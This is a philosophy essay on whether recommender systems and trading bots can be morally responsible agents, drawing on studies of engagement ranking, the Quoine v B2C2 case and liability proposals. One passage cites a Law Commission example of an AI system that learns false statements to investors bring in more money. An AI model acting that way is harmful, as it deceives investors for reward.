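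Milli and colleagues tested a possible defense of engagement ranking, that it gives people what they want, on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions it expressed and whether its author was hostile to political opponents, and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

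In the preprint of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the differences in standard deviations, based on how much the answers about the chronological tweets varied. Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). Users wanted the engagement tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted the political tweets among them less than the political tweets in the chronological feed (by 0.18). So, at least for politics, the ranking wasn't simply giving people what they said they wanted.

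Milli and colleagues also reordered the collected tweets by what each user said they wanted to see. This reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. Many people apparently don't mind hostility aimed at their opponents, so replacing clicks with considered preferences would not give a ranker anything like the judgment that hostility is wrong.

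The audit measured immediate reactions to single tweets, and Milli and colleagues point out that a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking on polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues looked for effects over a longer period in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), published in its final version in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their browser extension reordered feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's cooperation, and 1,256 American users took part during the 2024 presidential campaign.

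A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. The extension counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. After three days with unchanged feeds, one experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a week, while a parallel experiment inserted extra ones. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order.

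Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. That comparison makes the effects sound more certain than they are, since both intervals almost reach zero. Beckwith also notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the effects last.

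The two studies support different parts of the case against engagement ranking. The audit suggests that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile tweets in 2023, and the experiment suggests that moving hostile posts up or down changes how people feel about each other. The experiment does not show that ranking by engagement favours hostility, and in an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones.

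A two-degree change is small for one person, but a platform's ranker orders the feeds of millions. The condition of normative significance doesn't require a large effect anyway, and the evidence makes it likely that a ranker often meets the condition.

A ranker that uses only the formula above still fails the condition of judgmental capacity. Like the thermostat on the neonatal ward, it doesn't detect what makes its choice serious. A newspaper editor who put the insult on the front page because it would bring in letters could at least understand the complaint that the insult was vicious. The ranker can register viciousness only through the replies it provokes, and those replies raise the insult's score.

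### A penalty for hostility

Engineers can account for hostility in the ranking formula. Researchers designed a ranker to make toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely, and to reduce the influence of people who post extremely often (Northwestern University, 2026). They found that it cut exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment of the platform.

Suppose the company subtracts 0.30 from the score of any post that a classifier labels hostile. With a reply weight of 5, the insult's score falls from 0.85 to 0.55, below the bicycle guide's 0.60. Does the ranker now judge that hostility is wrong?

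The weak reading requires a state that marks options as permitted or forbidden, but the penalty lowers an option's score without forbidding it. If the chance of a reply to the insult rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the insult scores 1.05 even after the penalty and returns to the top. Someone who thinks it is wrong to stir up hatred might still weigh that wrong against other considerations, but they wouldn't normally count furious replies in the insult's favour.

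The company could instead keep labelled posts off the first page of the feed, however many replies they would attract. On the weak reading, the ranker would then count as judging it wrong to show hostile posts there. This judgment is harder to dismiss than the engine's refusal to make illegal moves, because the rule concerns something that matters morally. The ranker also faces a morally significant choice, and its label controls what it does. So on the weak reading the ranker meets all three conditions, although hardly anyone would think it could owe them an apology.

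The experiments by Piccardi and colleagues give a good reason to reject the weak reading. Both used the same eight attitudes and the same threshold to pick out hostile posts. In one, the label sent a post down the feed, and in the other, it made a post eligible for promotion. If a label that guides behaviour were enough for a moral judgment, one version of the extension would have judged hostility bad and the other would have judged it good. Moving a participant to the other experiment would have reversed the extension's moral outlook. More plausibly, the label only described the posts, and the researchers decided what to do about them.

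Outside influence, such as indoctrination, can also reverse people's moral views. But a person who has come to think that hostility is good will usually have other beliefs that conflict with this, such as that it is wrong to humiliate a neighbour, and someone else can point out the conflict. The ranker has no other views that could conflict with the new instruction.

On the strong reading, the ranker still fails, but it has one of the required abilities. Its language model can apply the eight categories to posts it has never seen, and Piccardi and colleagues report that its scores correlate highly with human judgments. But the ranker can't consider an objection. Suppose a user quotes a violent threat to condemn it, and the language model labels the post hostile. The model might well be able to discuss the mistake if asked, but in this system it only supplies a score, so that ability has no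 effect on the ranking.

On some platforms, a reader who objects to a post can click "Show Less", but the click doesn't indicate whether the reader found the post cruel, dull or repetitive. At most, the system can learn that this reader wants fewer posts of that kind, not that there was something wrong with showing the post to anybody.

An objection can even have the opposite of its intended effect. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that X's feed amplifies engaging content that conflicts with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to confront them, and that the system then shows these users more of the same. Nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. If it is right, a reader who tells an author that a post is cruel becomes more likely to see another cruel post, because the ranker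 uses the objection only to predict that the reader will reply again.

### Accountability without responsibility

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders would probably call the ranker a moral agent even without the penalty. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count any interactive, autonomous and adaptable system as a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, and adaptable if it can change the rules it operates by.

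A ranker that keeps learning passes this test. It reacts to clicks and influences what people click on next, it can update itself while nobody is using it, and new data change how it scores posts. The two studies suggest that it can also do harm. The household thermostat fails because its rule never changes, and a chess engine in an ordinary game does neither good nor evil.

Floridi and Sanders separate responsibility from accountability, which in their sense means being the source of some good or evil. They do not conclude that such a system deserves blame. If a ranker is accountable for making people more hostile, engineers have a reason to correct it or switch it off, but nobody has a reason to resent it. Their view therefore doesn't help List and Pettit accept the machine as fit to be held responsible. Floridi and Sanders also require much less of a "moral agent" than List does.

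In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), the philosopher Philip Brey objects to this use of the term. He says that moral agents, as philosophers usually understand them, can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected to behave morally, and are responsible for what they do. He agrees with his opponents that we should choose concepts for their usefulness, but he thinks that applying this one to things hides an important difference in how people can deal with things and agents. Engineers can argue with a driver, but they can only redesign or remove a speed bump. The ranker is like the speed bump in this respect, since engineers can change its behavior by adjusting its weights but not by arguing with it.

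Brey calls anything that helps to determine a moral outcome a "moral factor". In his terms, a ranker that promotes insults because they attract replies is a negative moral factor, and an accidental one if nobody intended the hostility. A ranker with a penalty for insults is an intentional positive factor, at least if the penalty works. Brey holds that only human beings bear responsibility. List and Pettit would also hold the company responsible, but they could accept the rest of his description.

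Floridi and Sanders can reply that their vocabulary lets people criticise a system without first finding a human culprit. This is useful when thousands of engineers have worked on a ranker and none of them intended the harm. But people can make the same criticism in Brey's vocabulary without implying that the ranker has any grasp of right and wrong, so his position seems stronger. Brey accepts that more advanced systems may one day deliberate about moral questions, and suggests calling them "quasi-moral agents".

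Deborah Johnson also denies that computers are moral agents, calling them "moral entities but not moral agents" in the title of her 2006 paper. Brey cites her in support of two reasons why artificial agents can't be responsible: they lack free will, and they can't feel pleasure or pain. He reports that in an earlier paper with Thomas Powers, Johnson was willing to call even a speed bump an agent, but placed the responsibility with the people who gave it its function.

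That earlier claim about responsibility fits the ranker well. Somebody decided that a reply should count 5 and not 1, and keeping that weight after an audit has revealed its effects is a decision too. The two reasons Brey cites are less convincing. List has argued that a system can have free will even if its program is deterministic. And a company can't feel pleasure or pain either, so those who hold companies responsible can't exclude the ranker on this ground.

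In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Fabio Tollon (2019) offers another reply to objections of this kind. He argues that requiring inner states for moral agency runs into the problem of other minds, since nobody can observe such states even in other people. He defends a functional account instead, and concludes that a machine may one day be responsible for something no human is responsible for, whether or not anyone can punish it. This may undermine a bad reason for excluding the ranker, but it gives no reason to include it. The ranker's inability to consider an objection is a functional failure, which we can see without knowing whether the ranker has feelings.

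### Laukyte's argument from companies

Migle Laukyte (2017) comes closer to defending machine responsibility on List and Pettit's own terms. *Artificial agents among us* argues that artificial agents can bear responsibility, as companies can, if they are rational and interactive. For her, an agent is rational if its behaviour is consistent with some piece of reasoning, even if the agent itself doesn't reason. It is interactive if it affects other agents or they affect it.

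The ranker is rational and interactive in these senses, but so is the thermostat on the neonatal ward. Laukyte says nobody would hold a thermostat responsible just for being rational, so she adds interaction as a requirement. But she also says anything that acts in an environment is interactive, so this requirement can't exclude the thermostat. Her argument therefore depends on the three conditions she then applies to machines.

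Laukyte illustrates normative significance with a military robot that encounters a child soldier about to shoot at civilians. Whatever the robot does will matter morally, even if moral considerations play no part in its decision. The same is true of the ranker. To argue that machines can have control, she extends List and Pettit's comparison between companies and brains. Neurons don't deprive a person of control, and members don't deprive a company of it, so she argues that designers needn't deprive a machine of it. The comparison is imperfect because neurons and members are parts of the agent and designers are not. The ranker's engineers can also change its weights at any time. Laukyte herself says that a properly autonomous machine can select its ends as well as its means, which an ordinary ranker can't do.

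Laukyte admits that judgment is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. She requires an agent to recognise what makes a situation a moral one and to understand that some outcomes matter more than others, or at least to behave in a way that lets us infer such an understanding. Her example is an agent that has to divide a resource between people with competing claims and has some grasp of harm, desert and fairness. A ranker also divides a scarce resource, readers' attention, among the people who post. If it has a penalty for hostility, a generous observer might infer that it thinks hostile authors deserve less attention.

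She responds to the difficulty partly by saying that machines may learn to reason about moral questions in future. List would agree, but that possibility doesn't make a present-day ranker responsible. She also appeals to Dennett's intentional stance, saying that we can interpret a machine's behaviour as consistent with practical reasoning, and perhaps predict it that way, without assuming that the machine has a thinking mind.

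But treating the ranker as a moral reasoner leads to false predictions. Suppose that hostile authors start posting their insults as pictures, which a text-only classifier can't label, and that hundreds of readers reply to complain. Someone who thought hostility was wrong might miss the pictures at first, but would take an interest in them once readers complained. The ranker counts the complaints as replies and moves the pictures up. We can predict this if we know that it subtracts 0.30 from labelled posts and raises posts that get replies, but not if we suppose that it disapproves of hostility.

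Unlike the ranker, the company that runs it has staff who can read the complaints, ask what the penalty was for, and either extend it to pictures or explain why they won't. If the staff read the complaints and the company still leaves the pictures at the top because they bring in replies, it is the company that owes its users an apology.

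## The trading bot with a compliance filter

To support his view that corporations can be moral agents, List says that well-organised ones have procedures for judging what is permissible and for acting on those judgments, and that many have compliance departments and ethics committees. But software can do much of a compliance department's work. A trading bot can check each order against a list of rules, block any order that breaks one, and log the rule. If the department is evidence that a company makes moral judgments, the software looks like evidence that the bot makes them too, which makes this bot the hardest of the simple machines to exclude.

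### One order

Suppose a bank runs a bot that buys and sells shares with the bank's own money. One morning, shares in a drug maker cost £20.00, and the bot's forecast, which uses only public data, puts them at £20.60 within the hour. Dealing costs 10p a share, so an order for 10,000 shares has an expected gain of

10,000 × (£20.60 − £20.00 − £0.10) = £5,000.

The next best order, for shares in a supermarket, has an expected gain of £3,000, so the bot selects the drug maker.

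The order passes through the filter before it goes out. Rule 14 forbids any trade in a company on the bank's restricted list. The drug maker is on the list because another department of the bank is advising a client who secretly plans to take it over, and the share price will jump when the news comes out. The filter marks the order as forbidden, blocks it and adds the line "order 5127, rule 14" to the log. The bot sends the supermarket order instead.

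The table compares the bot with a bank where a compliance officer checks orders by hand. It uses the weak reading of judgment, which requires only sorting that guides behaviour.

| Condition | The bot | The bank with an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Normative significance | The order would take advantage of shareholders who know less than the bank | The same |
| Judgmental capacity | The filter has the order and the restricted list, and marks the order as forbidden | The officer has the order and the restricted list, and marks the order as forbidden |
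| Relevant control | The mark blocks the order, which would otherwise have gone out | The officer's refusal stops a trader who would otherwise have bought the shares |

On this reading, the bot meets all three conditions in the same way as the bank. It also lacks some of the earlier machines' defects. The chess engine's rules concerned only chess, while rule 14 protects people from unfair dealing. Enough furious replies could outweigh the recommender's penalty for hostility, but the bot's filter blocks any order that breaks rule 14, however large the expected gain.

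If a compliance department's refusal counts as the bank's judgment, it is hard to see why the filter's mark shouldn't count as the bot's. One might object that the filter only constrains the bot from outside, since the part that picks orders would still buy the drug maker every time if it could. But the same may be true of a bank's traders. Banks have compliance departments partly because some traders would otherwise buy whatever was profitable.

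### Programmed constraints and training examples

List describes two ways to engineer moral agency in an AI system. Engineers can write moral norms in a form a machine can implement and program them in as constraints, or they can train the system on a large database of moral decisions so that it learns to judge new situations. He compares the second method to training a system on chest X-rays paired with diagnoses. Constraints make it easier to verify in advance that the system will comply, but moral norms are extremely difficult to write down systematically. Training may come closer to human moral judgment if the database is large enough, but the system's compliance is harder to verify.

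Taken literally, this account counts the bot as a moral agent. The bank has turned a norm against exploiting secrets into a rule and a list, and the program enforces them. List would probably resist this conclusion, since he doubts that instructions could cover every situation a self-driving car might meet. But trading is much narrower than driving, and a few dozen rules might cover nearly every order the bot could place. If a machine became a moral agent whenever its constraints covered its work well enough, engineers could make it one just by giving it a narrower job. It is more plausible that a moral agent must also be able to deal with cases its rules don't cover, so programmed constraints may be part of a moral agent but aren't enough to make one.

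The restricted list does not cover such cases. Suppose a small laboratory makes most of its money by supplying the drug maker, so its shares will also jump when the takeover becomes public. Because nobody has put the laboratory on the list, the filter lets the bot buy its shares, although this takes advantage of the sellers in much the same way.

A filter trained on 50,000 orders that the bank's officers had approved or refused might do better. It might block the laboratory order because that order resembled ones the officers had refused. But the filter would only predict what an officer would do, with an output such as a 93% chance of refusal. It would not judge whether the officer would be right. If the officers had always let one favoured trader break the rules, the filter would learn to let him through as well. The bank would also lose the entry in the log, since a trained filter may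 have no particular rule to cite. Neither kind of filter lets the bot consider whether an order ought to go through.

### Arguing with rule 14

Suppose the client announces the takeover at eleven o'clock and the compliance officer forgets to update the list. The bank no longer has a secret to exploit, but the filter keeps blocking orders for the drug maker. If a trader tells the officer that the reason for the ban is gone, the officer can check and lift the ban. Telling the bot would achieve nothing, so somebody would have to edit the list.

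The bot therefore lacks what Pettit calls conversability. It can't take up an objection, ask whether rule 14 is a good rule, or recognise that the rule's purpose also covers the laboratory. Its log doesn't adequately explain its decisions either. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, says that when public authorities are legally required to give reasons, those reasons should generally be enough for people to understand why the authority decided as it did, which factors it took into account, and whether they might challenge the decision. The log entry "Order 5127, rule 14" falls well short of this standard, because it identifies a rule without explaining what the rule is for or why it should still apply after eleven o'clock.

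A more detailed log would not solve the problem. List discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", which, like a flight recorder, would store sensor readings and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after an accident. With one, investigators could explain why the bot blocked the order, but the bot still could not defend the decision or admit that it was a mistake.

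Some companies are not much better at this. Suppose a small brokerage's compliance department consists of three clerks who compare each order with a printed restricted list, stamp it, write the rule number in a ledger, and send away anyone who wants to argue. You can't reason with this department any more than with the filter, so having a compliance department can't be enough to make a company a moral agent. An ethics committee is better evidence of moral agency, provided its members discuss what the rules are for and have the power to change them.

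The brokerage as a whole may still be conversable. If customers can take a complaint to the directors, and the directors can ask what a rule is for and rewrite the manual, the brokerage has the capacity to respond to reasons, even if it rarely uses it. On Pettit's account, it then deserves blame for not using it. Public law in England and Wales treats public authorities similarly. The Law Commission notes that an authority with discretion should consider individual circumstances and should not apply a policy inflexibly, so an official who says that the policy left no choice is describing a fault in how the authority made its decision.

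The bank's managers can rewrite the bot's rules too, but they are not part of the bot, whereas the directors are part of the brokerage. Suppose the brokerage takes its rules from a parent company, and nobody inside the brokerage, including the directors, can question them. The brokerage is then in the same position as the bot, and the parent company is a better target for blame. List can accept this, because he thinks that whether an organisation meets the conditions depends on how it is set up. But he would also have to accept that some companies fail the conditions even though their compliance departments work as intended.

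### Good behaviour as membership

Conversability may be too strict a requirement. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that a robot can be a responsible member of the moral community if it reliably follows moral rules, whatever goes on inside it. She starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that a responsible agent is a fitting target of responses such as resentment and gratitude, and asks what these responses track.

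Gogoshin gives the example of a man who promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. When the friend finds out, his resentment stings, which gives the man a reason to keep his promises in future. But the sting isn't why breaking the promise was wrong, since it would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly shapes only behaviour, much as conditioning does. People also can't observe each other's motives. They seldom ask why someone did the right thing, and when they ask why someone did the wrong thing, the answer may be a rationalisation. She therefore argues that the practice of holding people responsible requires only that they can reliably conform to moral norms.

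The bot has this capacity for the restricted list but not when the laboratory comes up. Even a purely behavioural test may therefore require more than a filter if it covers a wide enough range of situations. Gogoshin leaves it to others to find out whether engineers can build machines that pass.

The test also seems to misdescribe resentment. If the man missed the move because a car hit him on the way, his friend would have nothing to resent, even though the man would still have failed to turn up. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives after wrongdoing, but thinks this mainly affects how they punish and not their first response. In this example, the man's reason for not coming determines whether he did anything wrong at all. People can be wrong about motives because they are hard to observe, but that doesn't make motives irrelevant. The difficulty also doesn't arise with a simple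 bot, because an engineer can read the program and see that only the list made a difference.

Her view has a stranger consequence for habitual offenders. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible, even though others treat them as responsible. So a trader who had exploited secrets throughout his career would not be responsible for doing so, while a bot that had never broken a rule would be a responsible agent.

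Gogoshin admits that robots in the foreseeable future can't feel guilt, and that it may never be appropriate to blame one. She replies, following the philosopher Angela Smith, that being blameworthy is different from being someone others ought to blame. With people, this often depends on who is doing the blaming. A colleague who exploited the same secrets may be in no position to blame the trader, but the shareholders the trader cheated are. But if nobody could ever appropriately blame the bot, it is hard to see how it could be a proper target of blame. It might belong to a community of rule-followers and still not be fit to be held responsible in Pettit's sense.

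### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Courts face a related problem when a legal rule depends on what somebody knew and only software was involved at the time. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered thirteen trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The seller, B2C2, used software that traded with very little human involvement.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed its own orders on the exchange. That program made an estimated 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers. It stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin, and the existing ones dwindled over the next six days. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

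By then the best price for 1 ether was 10 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. This was the fallback price in B2C2's software. The software normally worked out its prices from other orders on the exchange, but its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added the fallback so that it could keep running if there were too few of them. It sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when they would have fetched 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible.

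Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. It had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake, or at least that it ought to have known and had acted unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were taking place, so the majority of the court looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. It did so because the software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and could do only what he had programmed it to do. The majority asked whether he wrote it when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to exploit this. It also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, since someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the software running may also be exploiting it.

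Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer can't realistically be said to know of a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The Singapore Court of Appeal answered that the programmer need not have foreseen the particular mistake, as long as he had foreseen that kind of mistake and designed the software to exploit it. It found that Boonen had not done this. He had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price. The majority also held that the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts, and Quoine lost on the contract claim.

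List could agree with the majority in looking for knowledge only in people. The majority used the program's determinism to trace the price back to Boonen, not to show that software can't control what it does. If Boonen had added a filter to block any sale at more than ten times the price on other exchanges, these trades would not have happened, and he would have deserved the credit.

This approach works less well for a trained filter. Such a filter may also give the same output for the same input, but no programmer chose that output, so a court might learn little by asking what the programmer intended.

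### Paying without being to blame

The Law Commission gives an example of how this could leave nobody liable. A company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements about the company's products bring in more money. No employee checks the messages. Under English law, the company commits an offence only if it knows a statement is false or is reckless about whether it is false, and the Commission thinks either could be difficult to prove. It adds that such a gap isn't necessarily a defect in the law, since people and companies also cause harm for which nobody is liable.

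Claims for compensation can fail for a similar reason. Under negligence law, a developer who took every reasonable precaution is not liable, even if the harm was foreseeable. Strict liability avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on fault. List suggests it for systems that engineers can't realistically turn into responsible agents. He expects it to encourage companies to make their systems safer and insure against the remaining risk.

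Another possibility, which a referee suggested to List, is vicarious liability, under which employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, not by what the defendant could understand. So a bot might act unreasonably in the legal sense while advancing its owner's purposes, and the owner might then be liable even if nobody could reason with the bot. List acknowledges this possibility but does not develop it.

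Suppose the restricted list fails to load one morning, the bot buys the drug maker's shares, and the sellers miss out on £8,000 when the takeover becomes public. Under strict liability for such losses, the bank would owe them the money even if it had tested the software thoroughly. Under vicarious liability, a court would ask whether the purchase fell below a reasonable standard. Either way, the bank would pay, and the court would not have to decide whether the bot could judge right and wrong. Legal liability for what a bot does is therefore no evidence that the bot is fit to be held responsible.

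Under English law, no one can sue or prosecute the bot itself either, because AI systems have no legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and appear in court in its own name. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on harms caused by AI starts from the same position and adds that people and businesses can be liable for such harms in a range of situations.

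The Law Commission discusses changing this but makes no proposal. Giving some AI systems legal personality might fill gaps in liability, but developers might also use the systems to shield themselves from claims. The Commission also remarks that the status seems intuitively wrong for a tool with a single task, such as filtering spam. A compliance filter is much the same kind of tool. Parliament could still make the whole bot a legal person and require it to hold money to pay claims. Legal systems have already given a form of legal personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, but that status doesn't lead people to blame the river for floods.

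## Thresholds and degrees of responsibility

The trading bot fails because nobody can reason with it, but many people and companies are also hard to reason with. A ten-year-old can respond to some objections but not others, and a brokerage may listen to complaints about its fees but not about its rules. One option is to set a threshold below which nothing is responsible. Another is to let responsibility come in degrees, so that the child has some and the bot has very little or none. Either approach might let List and Pettit keep their three conditions without having to blame simple machines.

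### Licences for machines

List thinks that an AI system above "a certain threshold of autonomy" is a new locus of agency, distinct from the people who design, own or operate it. Those people are responsible for what it does only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. He also suggests that AI systems can be more independent of people than companies are. What a company's members think and do determines what the company thinks and does, however complicated the relation, whereas the designers of an AI system only influence it causally.

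Crossing this threshold makes an action the system's own, but it does not make the system blameworthy. Similarly, a dog is distinct from its owner, but that does not make the dog blameworthy. List sets a higher threshold in his proposals for regulation, which are meant to stop people from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it". He would allow AI systems in high-stakes settings, as he would companies, only if they are fit to be held responsible. For AI systems, however, he would also accept legal representatives who are fit to be held responsible instead. A developer would have to show that the system meets the conditions, or somebody would have to accept a full transfer of responsibility for it, perhaps backed by insurance.

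The bank could use the second route and agree to answer for every order its bot places. The bot could then trade legally without being fit to be held responsible.

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva objects to both routes. He thinks that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because building it may be impossible and banning all other AI would mean losing its benefits. Even the best healthcare systems often misdiagnose patients or injure them through treatment. An AI system that made fewer mistakes would save lives even if it couldn't judge right and wrong, and regulators could test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. Da Silva was replying to List's 2021 paper and considered moral AI "highly theoretical" at the time, but his healthcare argument doesn't depend on how hard moral AI is to build.

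List could license the diagnostic system by the second route, but Da Silva thinks this route is unfair. If no human is fully responsible for a harm, a rule that makes somebody fully liable gives that person more responsibility than they deserve. It is also hard to decide who that person should be. The programmers of a system that keeps learning lose contact with it after the sale, and the hospital that buys it may not notice every change. Company directors, by contrast, have agreed to take on legal responsibility. For medicine, Da Silva instead proposes a no-fault insurance scheme, which would compensate injured patients without making anybody liable.

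A party can accept liability without accepting blame, which weakens Da Silva's objection. A bank can owe money for its bot's mistakes without being at fault, and a company that profits from a diagnostic system can reasonably agree in advance to pay for the injuries the system causes. Da Silva considers a similar reply and answers that someone still has to identify a party who can fairly accept liability. The company selling the system seems a good candidate, though he would say that this is just ordinary corporate liability. But a no-fault scheme would encourage safer systems, as List hopes strict liability will, only if the developers of more dangerous systems had to pay more into the fund.

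### What makes a cut-off arbitrary

In England and Wales, children become criminally responsible at the age of ten. A child's judgment doesn't change overnight at that age, but the courts need a clear rule, and a somewhat higher or lower age would also have given them one. A licensing threshold can be arbitrary in the same harmless way. Regulators can set it partly by weighing costs and benefits, as Da Silva does. They can't decide who deserves blame by weighing costs and benefits, because a diagnostic system doesn't become more or less blameworthy when more patients need it.

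One attempt to justify a less arbitrary line concerns agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) say that what an agent does always depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it can act, and its surroundings, all of which its actions and goals change in turn. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. They concluded that the leading language models of the time did not yet meet this standard. That conclusion is now of historical interest, and they suggested that a system combining existing designs might meet the standard.

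John Symons and Syed Abumusab prefer to study agency in terms of dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that a cut-off is still necessary because people treat agents differently from other things. They argue that we rely on machines but trust people, and that if language models were agents like us, we could leave them to work unsupervised. But trust also comes in degrees. A hospital may let a new doctor prescribe painkillers without supervision but require a second signature for anything stronger, so a difference in treatment doesn't show that there is a sharp line between agents and everything else.

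Their standard is more demanding than List's definition of an intentional agent, and it probably excludes the trading bot, whose filter applies the same rules regardless of the bot's history. A company could pass, since its records and past decisions affect what it does next. The cat also passes, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for the glass. Raising the standard for agency can therefore exclude some machines, but we can't use it to decide which of the remaining agents are fit for blame.

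A better threshold is the point where a new kind of response becomes possible. There is no point in addressing a complaint to a system unless at least some objections can change what it does by giving it a reason. A threshold between none and some is less arbitrary than one between 49% and 51%. It also allows for degrees of responsibility above it, because one agent may be able to respond to many more such reasons than another. But the threshold is very low, and an agent that can respond to only one kind of objection may not deserve much blame for anything else.

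### Being responsible in part

Pettit exempts agents that lack one of the required abilities, but treats partial impairment of an ability as an excuse that reduces the blame. A tired nurse who misreads a label may have such an excuse.

List also gives a reason for treating some agents as responsible before they fully are. Parents hold children responsible for breaking promises partly so that the children will learn to think about their promises and keep them. He notes that he and Pettit defend a similar "developmental rationale" for holding groups responsible. This helps with the ferry company, whose disorganisation might excuse it. If the public blames a company that has no procedure for taking up safety complaints, its directors have a reason to create one. This justifies treating the company as responsible from now on, but it doesn't show that the company was fit for blame when the ship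 sank. It also gives no reason to blame the trading bot, because only the bank's managers could learn from the blame.

In *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility*, Justin Coates and Philip Swenson (2013) argue that agents are more or less responsible depending on how well they can recognise reasons and react to them. This builds on an account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which responsible agents must be able to do both. Coates and Swenson measure how well an agent reacts by how different things would have to be for the agent to act otherwise when given a sufficient reason to. A trader who would stop cheating if a colleague frowned is more reactive than one who would stop only if the police arrived. They measure how well an agent recognises reasons by the intelligibility of the pattern of reasons it recognises.

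If we count a name on the restricted list as a reason, the trading bot is highly reactive on this account, because it would have left the small laboratory's shares alone if somebody had just added the laboratory's name. But it does badly at recognising reasons. The pattern of reasons it recognises makes little sense as an understanding of unfair dealing, since it leaves out the laboratory and still includes the drug maker after the takeover is public.

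Dana Nelkin (2016) argues in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* that even a very fine measure of responsiveness doesn't fully determine how much praise or blame people deserve, which can also depend on how difficult the right action was and how much they would have had to sacrifice. A sailor who would lose his job by reporting an open door is less blameworthy for keeping quiet than one who would lose nothing.

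The link between difficulty and blame doesn't transfer well to the bot. Switching from the drug maker to the supermarket lowers the bank's expected gain by £2,000, but it requires no effort or sacrifice from the bot. If blame simply rose as difficulty fell, the bot would deserve more blame for a bad trade than almost any human trader. Nelkin's account does not imply this, because difficulty only adjusts how much blame an already responsible agent deserves. So at least some differences in degree apply only to agents that are already above a threshold for responsibility.

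### Scoring the bot

Invented scores show how much depends on the way degrees are combined. Each agent gets a number from 0 to 1 for each of List and Pettit's conditions. The trading bot gets 0.9 for significance because its orders can cheat people. It gets 0.1 for judgment because it sorts orders by a rule it can't question, and 0.9 for control because the filter reliably stops the orders it marks. For comparison, the table also includes the thermostat on the neonatal ward and a fifteen-year-old who has shared a friend's secret.

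| | Significance | Judgment | Control | Average | Product | Lowest score | At least 0.5 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading bot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.1 | No, so 0 |
| Thermostat | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | No, so 0 |
| Fifteen-year-old | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.6 | Yes |

If an agent needs an overall score of 0.5 to count as responsible, averaging the condition scores admits all three agents, including the thermostat. Multiplying them excludes all three, including the teenager. Using the lowest score admits only the teenager, as does requiring at least 0.5 on each condition. The scores are the same in every case, so the rule for combining them determines whether the conditions admit too many agents, too few or neither.

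The average is the easiest rule to reject. List and Pettit treat each condition as necessary, but an average lets a high score on one make up for a zero on another. It also gives the thermostat a higher responsibility score on the ward than in a linen store, only because of what is in the room. The product and the lowest score avoid this, since a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero. But several moderately low scores make the product very low, which is why the teenager scores only 0.32.

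The scores are also open to dispute. On Pettit's version of control, something that hardly makes judgments has little control. If the bot's control score falls to 0.1 for this reason, its average drops to 0.37, and even the averaging rule excludes it.

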